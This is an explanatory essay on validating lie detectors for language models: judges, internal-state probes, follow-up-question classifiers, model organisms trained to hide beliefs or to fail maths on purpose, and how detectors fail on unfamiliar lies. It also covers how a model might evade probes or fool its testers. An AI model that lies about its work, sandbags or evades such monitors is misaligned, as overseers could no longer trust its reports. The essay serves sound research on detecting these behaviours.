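One detector is another language model that acts as a judge. Cooney and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 Pro a transcript that included the tested model's chain of thought, but left out the opening instructions in case they included an order to lie. They asked the judge what the tested model seemed to believe and whether its answer contradicted this. The judge rated from 0 to 10 how confident it was that the model had lied, and the researchers counted a rating of 8 or more as a lie.

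An answer probe uses the model's internal states instead. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the evaluation company Apollo Research published this method in 2025:

1. Tell the model to be honest and give it the beginning of a factual statement as its answer. Then tell it to be deceptive and give it the same words.
2. Record the model's internal states at the last few tokens (words or parts of words) in both cases.
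3. Train a classifier to tell the two sets of internal states apart.
4. Run the classifier on every token of a new answer and average the scores.

Because the words are the same under both instructions, the probe has to learn from a difference inside the model.

Cooney and colleagues developed a third method, the did-you-lie probe, hoping that asking a model about a lie would make the lie easier to detect. They told models to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it, and asked them which country a famous city is in. After each answer, they asked "did you lie?" and trained a classifier on the model's internal states as it produced the "yes" or "no". Some lying models answer "no", so the probe can't succeed just by learning that "yes" means a lie.

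Pacchiardi and colleagues' 2023 method needs only the model's output probabilities. After a suspicious answer, the tester asks the model 50 fixed, unrelated yes-or-no questions and records how much more probable "yes" is than "no" for each. A classifier learns which patterns of 50 numbers tend to follow a lie. This can work if whatever made the model lie also affects its later answers. In the original tests, the method reached an AUROC of 0.76 on lies told to achieve a goal.

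The judge had a fixed threshold. Cooney and colleagues set the thresholds for the other three detectors so that each flagged 1% of a model's answers to ordinary requests. This doesn't guarantee a 1% false positive rate on other material, such as questions about the model's own secrets.

### A mistake in setting a threshold

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies with a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. After they corrected the threshold, the detection rate on a set of role-played lies fell from 96% to 73.2%.

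The probe scores an answer by averaging over its tokens, so the threshold should be the score that 1% of ordinary answers exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the answers and found the score that 1% of tokens exceed. Suppose 95 ordinary answers have 200 tokens each, five have ten tokens each, and the short answers get the highest scores. The short answers make up 5% of the answers but only 0.3% of the tokens, so all five can exceed a threshold based on tokens. The false positive rate would then be 5% instead of 1%.

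The numbers in this example are invented, but the real error must have been in the same direction. The detector caught fewer lies with the corrected threshold, so the original threshold was too low and flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers.

A detection rate of 73% is still far higher than the voice programs' rate in the Oklahoma jail. But Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that the choice of threshold was unstable, and that small changes, such as using a different layer of the model, could greatly change the share of lies the probe caught.

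### Models that lie on instruction

To test the detectors on prompted lying, Cooney and colleagues gave trivia questions to 31 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. They wrote 64 instructions that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying, for instance through pressure, role-play or a direct order. Half of the lying instructions also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged. The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral instruction.

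All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and a general index of capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 across the detectors. A correlation of 1 would mean that a detector was always more accurate on the more capable of any two models. This table shows balanced accuracy for five of the models.

| Model | Capability index | Judge | Answer probe | Did-you-lie probe | Unrelated questions |
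|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 98% | 84% | 73% | 78% |
| GLM-5.1 | 51 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 89% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 42 | 97% | 95% | 93% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 53% | 84% | 74% | 84% |
| Qwen3 4B | 14 | 85% | 64% | 68% | 74% |

This trend is the main reason for optimism about lie detection. Cooney and colleagues think models probably represent whether they are being honest, and this representation may become more accessible as models improve. If so, detectors will work best on the most capable models, which could do the most harm by lying.

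Hopkins and colleagues found something similar when they asked models to spot lies in transcripts of their own conversations. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, while the smallest models were near chance. Models did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked "Did you lie?"

But the trend is uneven. The did-you-lie probe did slightly worse on Kimi K2.6 than on Llama 3.3 70B, a much weaker model. Llama does not write out its reasoning, so the judge had only its answers to go on, which partly explains the judge's improvement. The models were not told to hide their intentions in their chain of thought, and more capable models may be better at hiding them. The trend also covers only lies that the models were prompted to tell.

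### Models trained to lie

An instruction to lie may itself leave traces that a detector can detect. Researchers can avoid this by training a model to lie without instruction, but then they must show that the model believes the opposite of what it says.

Cooney and colleagues built new model organisms because of what they found when they surveyed seven earlier families. The makers of three families had checked only how the models behaved. Three other families came with some evidence of belief, but the models might have learned a habit instead. For example, one model that gives hints about a secret word without ever saying it could have learned which hints to give without representing the word itself.

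The best evidence was for the "Gender Secret" family, in which each model believes the user is a man or believes the user is a woman, but denies knowing the user's gender. However, in new situations, an earlier model that was supposed to believe the user was a woman assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

To make their own version, Cooney and colleagues wrote an instruction telling a model that the user was a woman. The instruction told the model to use this fact in its reasoning but never to admit knowing it. They collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions and had GPT-5.5 make small corrections. They then deleted the instruction and trained the model on the corrected responses, so that it would behave the same way without being told to.

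When a user asks this model whether they are male or female, it writes in its chain of thought that it knows the user is female but should deny it. Its answer is that it has no information about the user's gender. If the user asks about their age or hair colour instead, the model truthfully gives much the same answer. A detector therefore has to distinguish a false "I don't know" from a true one:

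- The judge can read the admission in the chain of thought.
- The answer probe gets only the internal states during the denial.
- The did-you-lie probe gets the internal states when the model answers the follow-up question.
- The classifier on unrelated questions depends on whether the lie changes answers about other subjects.

Cooney and colleagues built 13 such organisms from two Qwen models. Some had other secrets, such as making up citations or deliberately getting maths questions wrong. The results of the probes and the classifier still fell sharply, even though the researchers trained them afresh for each organism. The table gives medians.

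| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probe | 85% | 52% | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 81% | 65% | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge reached a balanced accuracy of 82% on the trained lies. This overstates its ability to detect lies, because the test included only lies that the organisms had revealed in their chain of thought, which the judge read.

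The answer probe tended to score lies above honest answers (AUROC 0.75), even though its balanced accuracy was close to chance. Part of the problem was therefore the threshold, which came from ordinary requests. An investigator with some labelled examples from the same model could choose a better threshold, but with an AUROC of 0.75 the probe would still make many mistakes.

Training caused only part of the fall. Cooney and colleagues also used the Gender Secret instruction to make an unmodified Qwen model tell the same lie. The answer probe and the unrelated questions had balanced accuracies of only 50% and 51%, so they could not detect this kind of lie even when it was prompted. The did-you-lie probe reached 85%, which suggests that training explains its poor result on the trained version.

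Both base models come from the same developer. The model organisms were trained on responses to an instruction, so they may resemble prompted models. A model that learned to lie by accident during ordinary training could be easier or harder to detect.

### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

The prompted Gender Secret test suggests that detectors trained on one kind of lie can miss another. Liars' Bench, a public collection that Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, allows a broader test. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 72,863 lies and honest responses in seven datasets, written by four open-weight models. On most of the datasets, answer probes were close to chance at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers.

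In November 2026, Goyal, Cen and Ho used part of this collection in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks on lies that language models were instructed to tell about simple facts, such as a claim that Bishkek is a type of Kyrgyz food. To prevent the kind of leakage that inflated iBorderCtrl's first results, they never used the same fact for both training and testing. With full access to the language models' internal states, the networks averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on new examples of the same kind of lie but 0.67 on other kinds.

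| Unfamiliar lie | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misdescribing its own character | 0.81 | – | – | 0.79 |
| Denying that it knows a dangerous fact | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.87 | – |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a dangerous question | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.74 | – |

Increasing the training data from 100 to 3,000 examples improved the probes' results on familiar lies, but lowered their average AUROC on unfamiliar ones from about 0.70 to 0.67. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie. Llama's results fit this explanation, because the probes transferred best to lies about its character, where the instructions could also tell it to lie.

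Bad labels may partly explain the low scores in the last row, since many of Llama's labels in this dataset did not match the judgments of the model Cooney and colleagues used to check them.

Hopkins and colleagues had the same difficulty when they retrained whole models as detectors instead of adding small probes. They collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings, trained Gemma models on half the types of lie and tested them on the rest. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but only to between 0.70 and 0.75 on the others. Training on examples in which a model falsely denied being able to make pictures out of text characters did help to detect deliberately bad chess. Both involve a false claim of inability, so the detectors may have learned to recognise that theme rather than lies in general.

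A detector can fail even when the subject matter stays the same. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compares false responses that models gave when instructed to with false responses they gave spontaneously. The AUROC was 0.90 to 1.00 for instructed deception but 0.53 to 0.72 for spontaneous deception. A company that tested this detector only on instructed lies would greatly overestimate how well it worked.

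### Reacting to the wording or the instruction

A high score on one of the Liars' Bench datasets can be misleading. In this dataset, a user announces a harmful plan and asks whether the model knows the answer to a dangerous question. The model lies if it denies knowing an answer that it has given elsewhere. Llama denies knowing the answer in 125 of its 139 lies and in 135 of its 2,000 honest answers. A detector that flagged every "I don't know" would therefore catch 90% of the lies and clear 93% of the honest answers, without any information about what the model knows.

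Al Zami and colleagues found that one of their own detectors did almost exactly this. They built it by comparing the model's internal states when it played characters who falsely deny knowing something with its internal states when it played characters who are honest about what they know. The detector had a balanced accuracy of 91%, but it flagged 95% of the honest denials and 88% of the lies, so it was mostly reacting to denials, whether true or false.

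Among only the answers that said exactly "I do not know the answer," the detector's AUROC fell to 0.71. Patterns picked at random from the model's internal states could reach 0.73 on the same answers.

Al Zami and colleagues had more success with a detector of knowledge instead of deceit. They took 60 questions that the model could certainly answer and 60 that nobody could, wrote the same denial after each, and measured how the model's internal states differed between the two sets. On identically worded denials, the method had an AUROC of 0.79 for Llama and 0.84 for Mistral. It only narrowly beat random patterns for Qwen and did not beat them for Gemma, though the Gemma test included only 34 lies. The method could help expose false claims of ignorance, but it does not address invented sources, which involve no such claim.

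They also found that a detector can have a good AUROC even when its threshold is useless. An ordinary answer probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on Llama's answers to the dangerous questions, but flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold. When the researchers instead set the threshold separately for each dataset, so that each detector flagged 1% of its honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies on average.

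The instruction before an answer can similarly mislead a detector. Von Klinski and colleagues tested earlier probes on the false answers of characters such as a flat-earther. At first, every false answer followed an instruction to play a character and every true answer followed an ordinary instruction, so a probe could do well just by recognising role-play. When the researchers put the true answers after the role-play instruction too, the did-you-lie probe's AUROC for Llama fell from 0.90 to 0.33, which means it tended to rate the true answers as more dishonest than the false ones.

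Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe scored 0.98 in both versions. They trained it partly on instructions that demand a wrong answer, with examples of both wrong answers that obey and right answers that disobey, so that it learns not to confuse obedience with honesty. The result shows that better training data can fix a known weakness, but they expect detectors to have other, undiscovered weaknesses.

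### Newer detectors

Cooney and colleagues suggested training detectors on a much wider range of deceptive behaviour. *Telling FIBS* (October 2026) describes a probe trained with a similar approach, on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples. On the seven kinds of organism that Cooney and colleagues created, this probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the did-you-lie probe.

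This is a large improvement, but the comparison is not quite fair. The new probe used internal states from the chain of thought as well as the answer, and the test again included only lies visible in the chain of thought. The new figure also covers organisms built from one Qwen model, while the older figure averages over two models. The did-you-lie probe remained slightly better on the model that deliberately fails at maths.

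The research groups Cadenza Labs and NDIF ran a contest in July 2026 that tested many other ideas. Their *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) describes it as a challenge to detect lies by models "induced to lie in different ways". EleutherAI, one of the competing teams, reports that the organisers' judge had an AUROC of about 0.96 on one of the two public datasets but only 0.56 on the other. The did-you-lie probe and the unrelated questions each averaged about 0.57 across the two datasets.

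EleutherAI's own method averaged 0.945. A smaller language model first answered the question without seeing the suspect answer, then broke the suspect answer into separate claims and judged whether they were deceptive. This is mostly fact-checking, so it works well when the smaller model can answer correctly. It would be less useful against a model that lied about its own goals or about research too advanced for the smaller model.

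Teams could submit a detector every 30 minutes and adjust it based on its score, so the public results probably overstate how well the methods work on new lies. Al Zami and colleagues later ran an ordinary answer probe on eight of the ten hidden datasets that decided the contest. Its AUROC of 0.78 would have placed fifth among the 30 published entries on those datasets. By contrast, the winning score on the public datasets was about 0.97.

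### Weak and strong hopes

Cooney and colleagues describe two hopes for lie detectors, and how good a detector must be depends on which one it has to fulfil. The weak hope is that it can serve as one of several tools for investigating a model, while the strong hope is that it can support claims about the model's beliefs with high confidence, such as 95%.

Suppose investigators think there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the model denies it. They use a detector with a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 99%, roughly what a balanced accuracy of 65% implies if the false positive rate really is 1%. If the detector flags the denial, the probability of a hidden goal rises from 20% to 88%. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to 15%. For an unflagged denial to lower the probability below 5%, the detector would need a sensitivity of about 79%. The detector could therefore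 give investigators a valuable lead but could not show that a model is safe. Repeating the question would not help much if the detector missed the same lie every time.

One argument for focusing on the weak hope is that people ultimately want to prevent harmful behaviour, whatever the model believes. A model might also pursue a bad goal without being aware of it. It could then honestly deny having the goal, and even a perfect lie detector would not flag the denial.

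The argument for the strong hope is that the most dangerous models may have to be aware of their goals. A model that carried out a long plan across many conversations without being caught would probably need to know what it was trying to achieve. Evidence that a model believes it has such a goal could be more informative than a single bad action, which might be a mistake the model would never repeat.

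Even excellent test results would not be enough for the strong hope, because investigators would also have to show that the results apply to the model in question. A capable model might recognise a test of lie detectors and tell easily detected lies, then lie more subtly in real use. A company's training might also make its model harder to catch than any model that outside researchers, with less computing power, could build. Cooney and colleagues did not train their organisms to evade the detectors, so their results do not show how well the detectors would work on a model that had learned to evade them.

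They think current methods fall far short of the strong hope but could still fulfil the weak one. The newer probes strengthen the case for the weak hope because they catch more of the lies that earlier methods missed.

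## How to validate a detector when few labels can be trusted

Researchers scored even the newest probes against labels from another fallible method. Such a test can still be useful if the tester knows what kind of mistakes the labels contain. Random mistakes usually make a good detector look worse than it is, while mistakes the detector shares make it look better.

### Random mistakes in the labels

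Suppose a detector has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and researchers test it on 500 lies and 500 honest statements. The labellers mislabel a random 10% of each group. The detector agrees with the label when both are right (90% × 90% = 81% of statements) or both are wrong (10% × 10% = 1%), so it appears to be 82% accurate. A perfect detector would appear to be 90% accurate.

If the tester knows how often the labels are wrong, the true accuracy is easy to recover:

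true accuracy = (apparent accuracy − label error rate) ÷ (1 − 2 × label error rate)

If a detector agrees with 82% of the labels and a random 10% of the labels are wrong, its true accuracy is (0.82 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 0.90. Careful reviewers can estimate the label error rate by rechecking a random sample of labels against better evidence. When GPT-5 reviewed Hopkins and colleagues' labels, about 25% changed. If all those changes corrected random mistakes, a detector with 90% accuracy would have scored 70% on the original labels.

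Random mistakes in the labels don't change which of two detectors scores higher, but they narrow the gap. With 10% of labels wrong, detectors that are 90% and 80% accurate would score 82% and 74%.

Wrong labels distort a detector's measured sensitivity much more when lies are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 statements are lies and 10% of labels are wrong. The labellers will mark 45 real lies and 95 honest statements as lies. A detector that correctly classifies 90% of lies and 90% of honest statements will flag about 50 of these 140, so its sensitivity will appear to be 36%. A tester with little time for rechecking should therefore start with the statements labelled as lies.

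### Mistakes that the detector shares

If 80% of the labels are right, a detector that copies them will appear to be 100% accurate, although it is right only 80% of the time. A detector that is right 90% of the time, with mistakes independent of the label errors, will score only 74% on the same labels, so an agency that chose by score would buy the worse detector.

A detector can learn to copy officials' judgments if developers train it on decisions by the same officials who label the test. Medical researchers can also be tempted to treat one fallible judge's decisions as the truth. Walter and Irwig give the example of assuming that a senior clinician's diagnosis is always right, "at least relative to junior students!"

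Reviewers need to recheck some cases where the detector and the label agree, as well as those where they disagree, because a detector that copies the labels never disagrees with them. In a random sample of 200 statements, they would find about 40 where the copying detector and the label were both wrong.

### Checking only the flagged cases

Another hypothetical detector examines 1,000 statements, 100 of which are lies. It flags 60 of the lies and 90 of the honest statements. Investigators check only the 150 flagged statements, correctly identify the 60 lies, and presume that the other 850 statements are honest. The detector's sensitivity then appears to be 100% when it is really 60%, because the 40 lies it missed are counted as honest statements.

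Statisticians call this verification bias. It can also inflate the polygraph's accuracy when researchers count only suspects who confessed as proven liars.

American police have relied on research with this weakness. Specially trained officers examine drivers and predict which type of drug a laboratory will find. Kane (2013), in *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, found that the two field studies behind the method included only people already arrested for impaired driving, so the studies could not show how many drugged drivers the police had let go.

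The officers had evidence besides the physical examination. In one of the studies, they made 682 drug predictions and drivers made 434 confessions. If an officer predicted a drug after every confession, 64% of the predictions followed a confession, and the study mostly measured whether officers can repeat what a driver has told them.

Testing everyone, as the Oklahoma researchers did, avoids the problem. When that costs too much, investigators can check a random sample of the unflagged cases. If they check 170 of the 850 unflagged statements in the example, they should find about eight lies. Because the sample is one in five, they multiply by five to estimate 40 missed lies, which gives the correct sensitivity of 60%.

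But chance has a large effect on small numbers. The estimated sensitivity would be 75% if the sample happened to contain four lies and 50% if it contained 12. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a medical example with 500 patients in which finding one missed case of cancer instead of two raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They also describe a published study that reported 100% sensitivity for a cervical cancer test, a figure that one missed case would have reduced to 70%.

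The precision of the estimate therefore depends mainly on how many missed lies the investigators find. If lies are rare, investigators may have to check thousands of unflagged statements to find a few dozen missed lies.

### Cases known to be honest

Testers can often find honest examples more easily than confirmed lies. Researchers found some by interviewing refugees who had no asylum claim to win. Testers can use such examples to bound a detector's false positive rate.

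If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest statements, the chance of it clearing 300 of them in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. A tester who sees no false positives in 300 independent cases can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For *n* cases, the limit is about 3 ÷ *n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude from a run of successful operations that a complication never happens.

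| Honest cases, none flagged | Upper limit on the false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 39 | 8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The first row is for the 39 refugees who completed the memory study. A rule that cleared all of them could still wrongly flag one in 13 similar people. If the detector flags one honest case, the upper limit on the false-flag rate rises to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so a tester would need about 470 cases to show that the rate is below 1%.

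The cases must be independent. A detector that misjudges a person tends to do so throughout an interview, so 300 answers from ten people may provide little more evidence than ten cases would. The upper limit would then be 26%. The honest cases must also resemble those the detector will be used on.

However many honest cases a detector clears, its sensitivity remains unknown.

### Two detectors and no ground truth

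Researchers can sometimes estimate a detector's accuracy without knowing which statements are lies. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed how to do this for two medical tests by giving both to everyone in two different groups. *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (2022) applies the method to machine-learning programs.

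Testing two lie detectors, A and B, on two groups of statements involves six unknowns: each detector's sensitivity and specificity, and the base rate of lies in each group. Both detectors, only A, only B, or neither may flag a statement. The shares of these four results add up to 100%, so each group provides three independent numbers. Two groups provide six, just enough to solve for the six unknowns. One group would provide only three numbers for five unknowns.

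The method relies on three assumptions:

- The base rate differs between the groups.
- Each detector is equally accurate in both groups.
- The detectors make independent mistakes. Among lies, A is no more likely to miss the ones that B misses, and among honest statements, A is no more likely to flag the ones that B flags.

Hui and Walter tried the method on the Mantoux and Tine tests, two skin tests for tuberculosis.

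| Group | Both positive | Only Mantoux positive | Only Tine positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School district | 14 | 4 | 9 | 528 |
| Sanatorium | 887 | 31 | 37 | 367 |

From these counts alone, they estimated that 2.7% of the school group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had tuberculosis, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. In an earlier study of 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by growing the bacteria in a laboratory, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% of cases and the Tine test 3.3%, so the method worked well here.

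The equations always have a second solution in which the sick and the healthy are swapped. To rule it out, the researchers have to assume that at least one test is better than chance. This is reasonable for an established tuberculosis test but not for every lie detector. In the Florida study, the manufacturer's own team flagged calm truths more often than stressful lies.

Shared mistakes are a more serious problem. In the next table, detector A has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and detector B has 70% and 80%. If their mistakes are independent, 56% of lies and 2% of honest statements will be flagged by both. If they tend to make the same mistakes, these figures rise to 62% and 6%, as in the last column, even though each detector's own accuracy stays the same.

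| | True value | Estimate, independent mistakes | Estimate, shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of A | 80% | 80% | 91% |
| Specificity of A | 90% | 90% | 97% |
| Sensitivity of B | 70% | 70% | 78% |
| Specificity of B | 80% | 80% | 85% |
| Base rate, group 1 | 50% | 50% | 48% |
| Base rate, group 2 | 10% | 10% | 16% |

If B copied A, the method would produce perfect accuracy estimates for both. No one could detect the mistake from the data, because six unknowns can fit six numbers exactly even when the assumptions are wrong.

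More data can help because two tests in three groups provide nine numbers for seven unknowns, as *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests* notes in a study of Covid tests. But statistical checks for shared mistakes are unreliable. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which shared mistakes. Three common checks identified the right pair only 10% to 12% of the time, and wrongly flagged the other two tests 50% to 65% of the time. Ignoring the shared mistakes typically inflated the estimated sensitivity of the two related tests by about nine percentage points.

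*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) found that the bias is generally small when a hidden factor has only a moderate effect on both tests. Statisticians can include shared mistakes in the model. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, recommend this even when researchers are unsure whether the tests share mistakes, because doing so reduces precision only slightly. But without outside information about the tests' accuracy, modeling shared mistakes normally requires at least four tests, according to *Bayesian approaches to modeling the conditional dependence between multiple diagnostic tests* (2001).

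Lie detectors are especially likely to share mistakes. Two voice programs that both react to fear would agree about many frightened honest people, and the method would count their agreement as evidence of lying. It would in effect measure how well the programs detect fear. Two probes trained on the same set of lies that a model was instructed to tell might both react to the instruction. Hui and Walter recommend tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. For a language model, that could mean a probe and a program that is given only a log of the model's actions.

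The assumption of equal accuracy in both groups is also doubtful. If one group of conversations gives a model a reason to lie and the other does not, the base rates of lying will differ, but the kinds of lie may differ too. The method is therefore more useful as a cross-check than as the main evidence for a detector.

### What to keep out of training

Testers need to hold back from training whatever they want the detector to handle later, as iBorderCtrl's developers did with whole people. For language models, this means holding back:

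- questions, including every rewording of them
- whole families of models, because two versions of Qwen may have a lot in common
- kinds of lie, together with the instructions that produce them

Goyal and colleagues' results show why findings from one model can't be assumed to hold for another. Their networks averaged an AUROC of 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma when given only the text of the models' replies. Access to the models' internal states therefore improved the results much more for Mistral than for Gemma.

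The number of kinds of lie in a test limits what it can show, however many examples of each kind it includes. Suppose a detector works on all eight kinds that the testers held back, with 1,000 examples of each. If the eight were a random sample of all kinds of lie, the detector could still fail on up to 31% of kinds, at 95% confidence. In practice, researchers choose lies they know how to produce and label, so the sample is not random.

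Testers should also choose the detector and its threshold before looking at the final test. If 64 useless detectors guessed independently on the same 100 statements, half of them lies, the best would probably get about 62 right. Some of Goyal and colleagues' charts show the best of 64 runs as measured on the test set, which indicates what the method can achieve with luck. The averages in their other charts are a better guide to what an auditor should expect.

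### Outside evidence for a model's lies

A log of a language model's actions on a computer can show that its denial is false, much as a urine test can for a person who denies using drugs. Suppose a company forbids a coding agent to open a confidential file, which contains an invented budget of £41,730. The agent opens the file, uses the figure in a calculation and then denies having seen it. The log alone shows only that the agent opened the file, and it might have done so without taking in the contents. The calculation shows that it used what it read. The agent may still have lost track of where the figure came from, so its denial may not be a lie.

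Testers can also plant a fact through training or through the model's instructions, then check whether the model uses it in unrelated tasks. Cooney and colleagues did this with belief-checked model organisms. The ones that deliberately fail at maths planned to fail on an average of 94% of new problems, including some disguised as hedge fund interview puzzles. This suggests the models had learned more than a response to particular wording.

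A test of what a model believes must not create that belief. Cooney and colleagues think that starting a model's reply with "The answer is" is fairly safe, but that including part of the answer may change what the model believes. Similarly, testers who retrain a secretive model to speak openly might teach it the secret again.

Even good outside evidence covers only some lies. It works best for checking statements about files, tests and facts that someone planted, and less well for statements about a model's goals.

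### How testing models differs from testing people

Researchers who test a lie detector on volunteers have to assume that it will work similarly on travellers or asylum applicants. With a language model, they can test the same system a company is going to release, and rerun it with small changes to see whether the detector is reacting to an instruction or a topic instead of a lie. But even 3,000 runs test only one model, which the company may replace within months.

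Testing a detector on the same AI system it will later judge also has a drawback, because the model may have had the chance to mislead its testers with clumsy lies. A smuggler at the border was probably not one of the volunteers in the lie detector's trials. Cooney and colleagues knew of no research that had directly studied this problem for lie detectors.

People can learn tricks to beat a polygraph, but developers can also train a model using the detector's feedback on each answer, which nobody can do with every traveller. If they reward the model for avoiding flags, it may learn to be honest or to lie in ways the detector misses. Testers can explore this risk by training a copy of the model to lie without being flagged and measuring how far the detector's sensitivity falls.

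People have similar nervous systems, so it was reasonable to look for a common sign of lying, though the signs psychologists found are weak. Nobody knows whether lies have anything in common inside a language model. Smith and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that only looks up stored replies in a huge table. Some replies might look like deliberate deception, but nothing in the table's internal codes would distinguish them from honest ones.

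They also give a more realistic example, a chess program that often uses a certain kind of attack. It might find each attack through a general search for good moves, with no internal feature that represents the attack. A language model might similarly produce different lies through different internal processes. A detector's success on one kind of lie would then be weak evidence that it works on another, and only tests on many kinds could show how far it generalises.

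### An invented validation plan

Suppose a company's coding agent reports on its own work, for example by stating that its program passed every test. The company wants a probe to flag reports that the agent believes are false. It freezes the probe and its threshold, then runs five checks.

| Check | Invented result | What the company could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 honest reports on separate tasks, confirmed by logs | No flags | The false positive rate on similar tasks is below about 0.1% |
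| 200 confirmed lies, 20 each of ten kinds held back from training | 140 flagged, with between 2 and 20 of each kind | The probe catches 70% of this collection, but may miss almost all lies of a new kind |
| All 300 flagged reports among 100,000 in real use | 240 lies | A flag is about 80% likely to be correct while the agent and its tasks stay the same |
| A random 2,000 of the 99,700 unflagged reports | 4 lies | The probe misses many lies in real use |
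| 200 confirmed lies by a copy of the agent trained to evade the probe | 10 flagged | The probe is unreliable if the agent learns to evade it |

The first three results would justify using the probe to decide which reports a person should examine, but not punishing the agent's user or cancelling a project because of a flag, since one flag in five is wrong.

The random check of unflagged reports gives the best estimate of sensitivity in real use. It found four lies in 2,000 reports, which suggests about 200 missed lies in all, so the probe caught 240 of about 440, or 55%. Because the estimate depends on only four lies, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 32% to 82%. If the company checked 20,000 unflagged reports and found 40 lies, the range would narrow to between 47% and 63%.

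An unflagged report has about a 0.2% chance of being a lie, compared with 0.44% for all reports, so the lack of a flag roughly halves a risk that was already small. If the company had other reasons to think a report was 50% likely to be a lie, the lack of a flag would reduce this only to about 31%.

The company could also use Hui and Walter's method, with two sets of tasks that have different base rates of lying and a second detector that is given only the action logs. If this put the probe's sensitivity at 95%, well above the range from the random check, the company should trust the random check and suspect that the two detectors miss the same lies.

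After the last result, the company should not reward the agent for avoiding flags, because that could teach it to evade the probe. It should also repeat the checks whenever it changes the agent. None of the five results would support a claim that the agent has no hidden goals, because all the confirmed lies were about its work.

An asylum office could carry out only part of this plan. It could measure false positives among refugees who have nothing to gain by lying, but it could not count the lies its detector missed because it has no record of what happened to each applicant.
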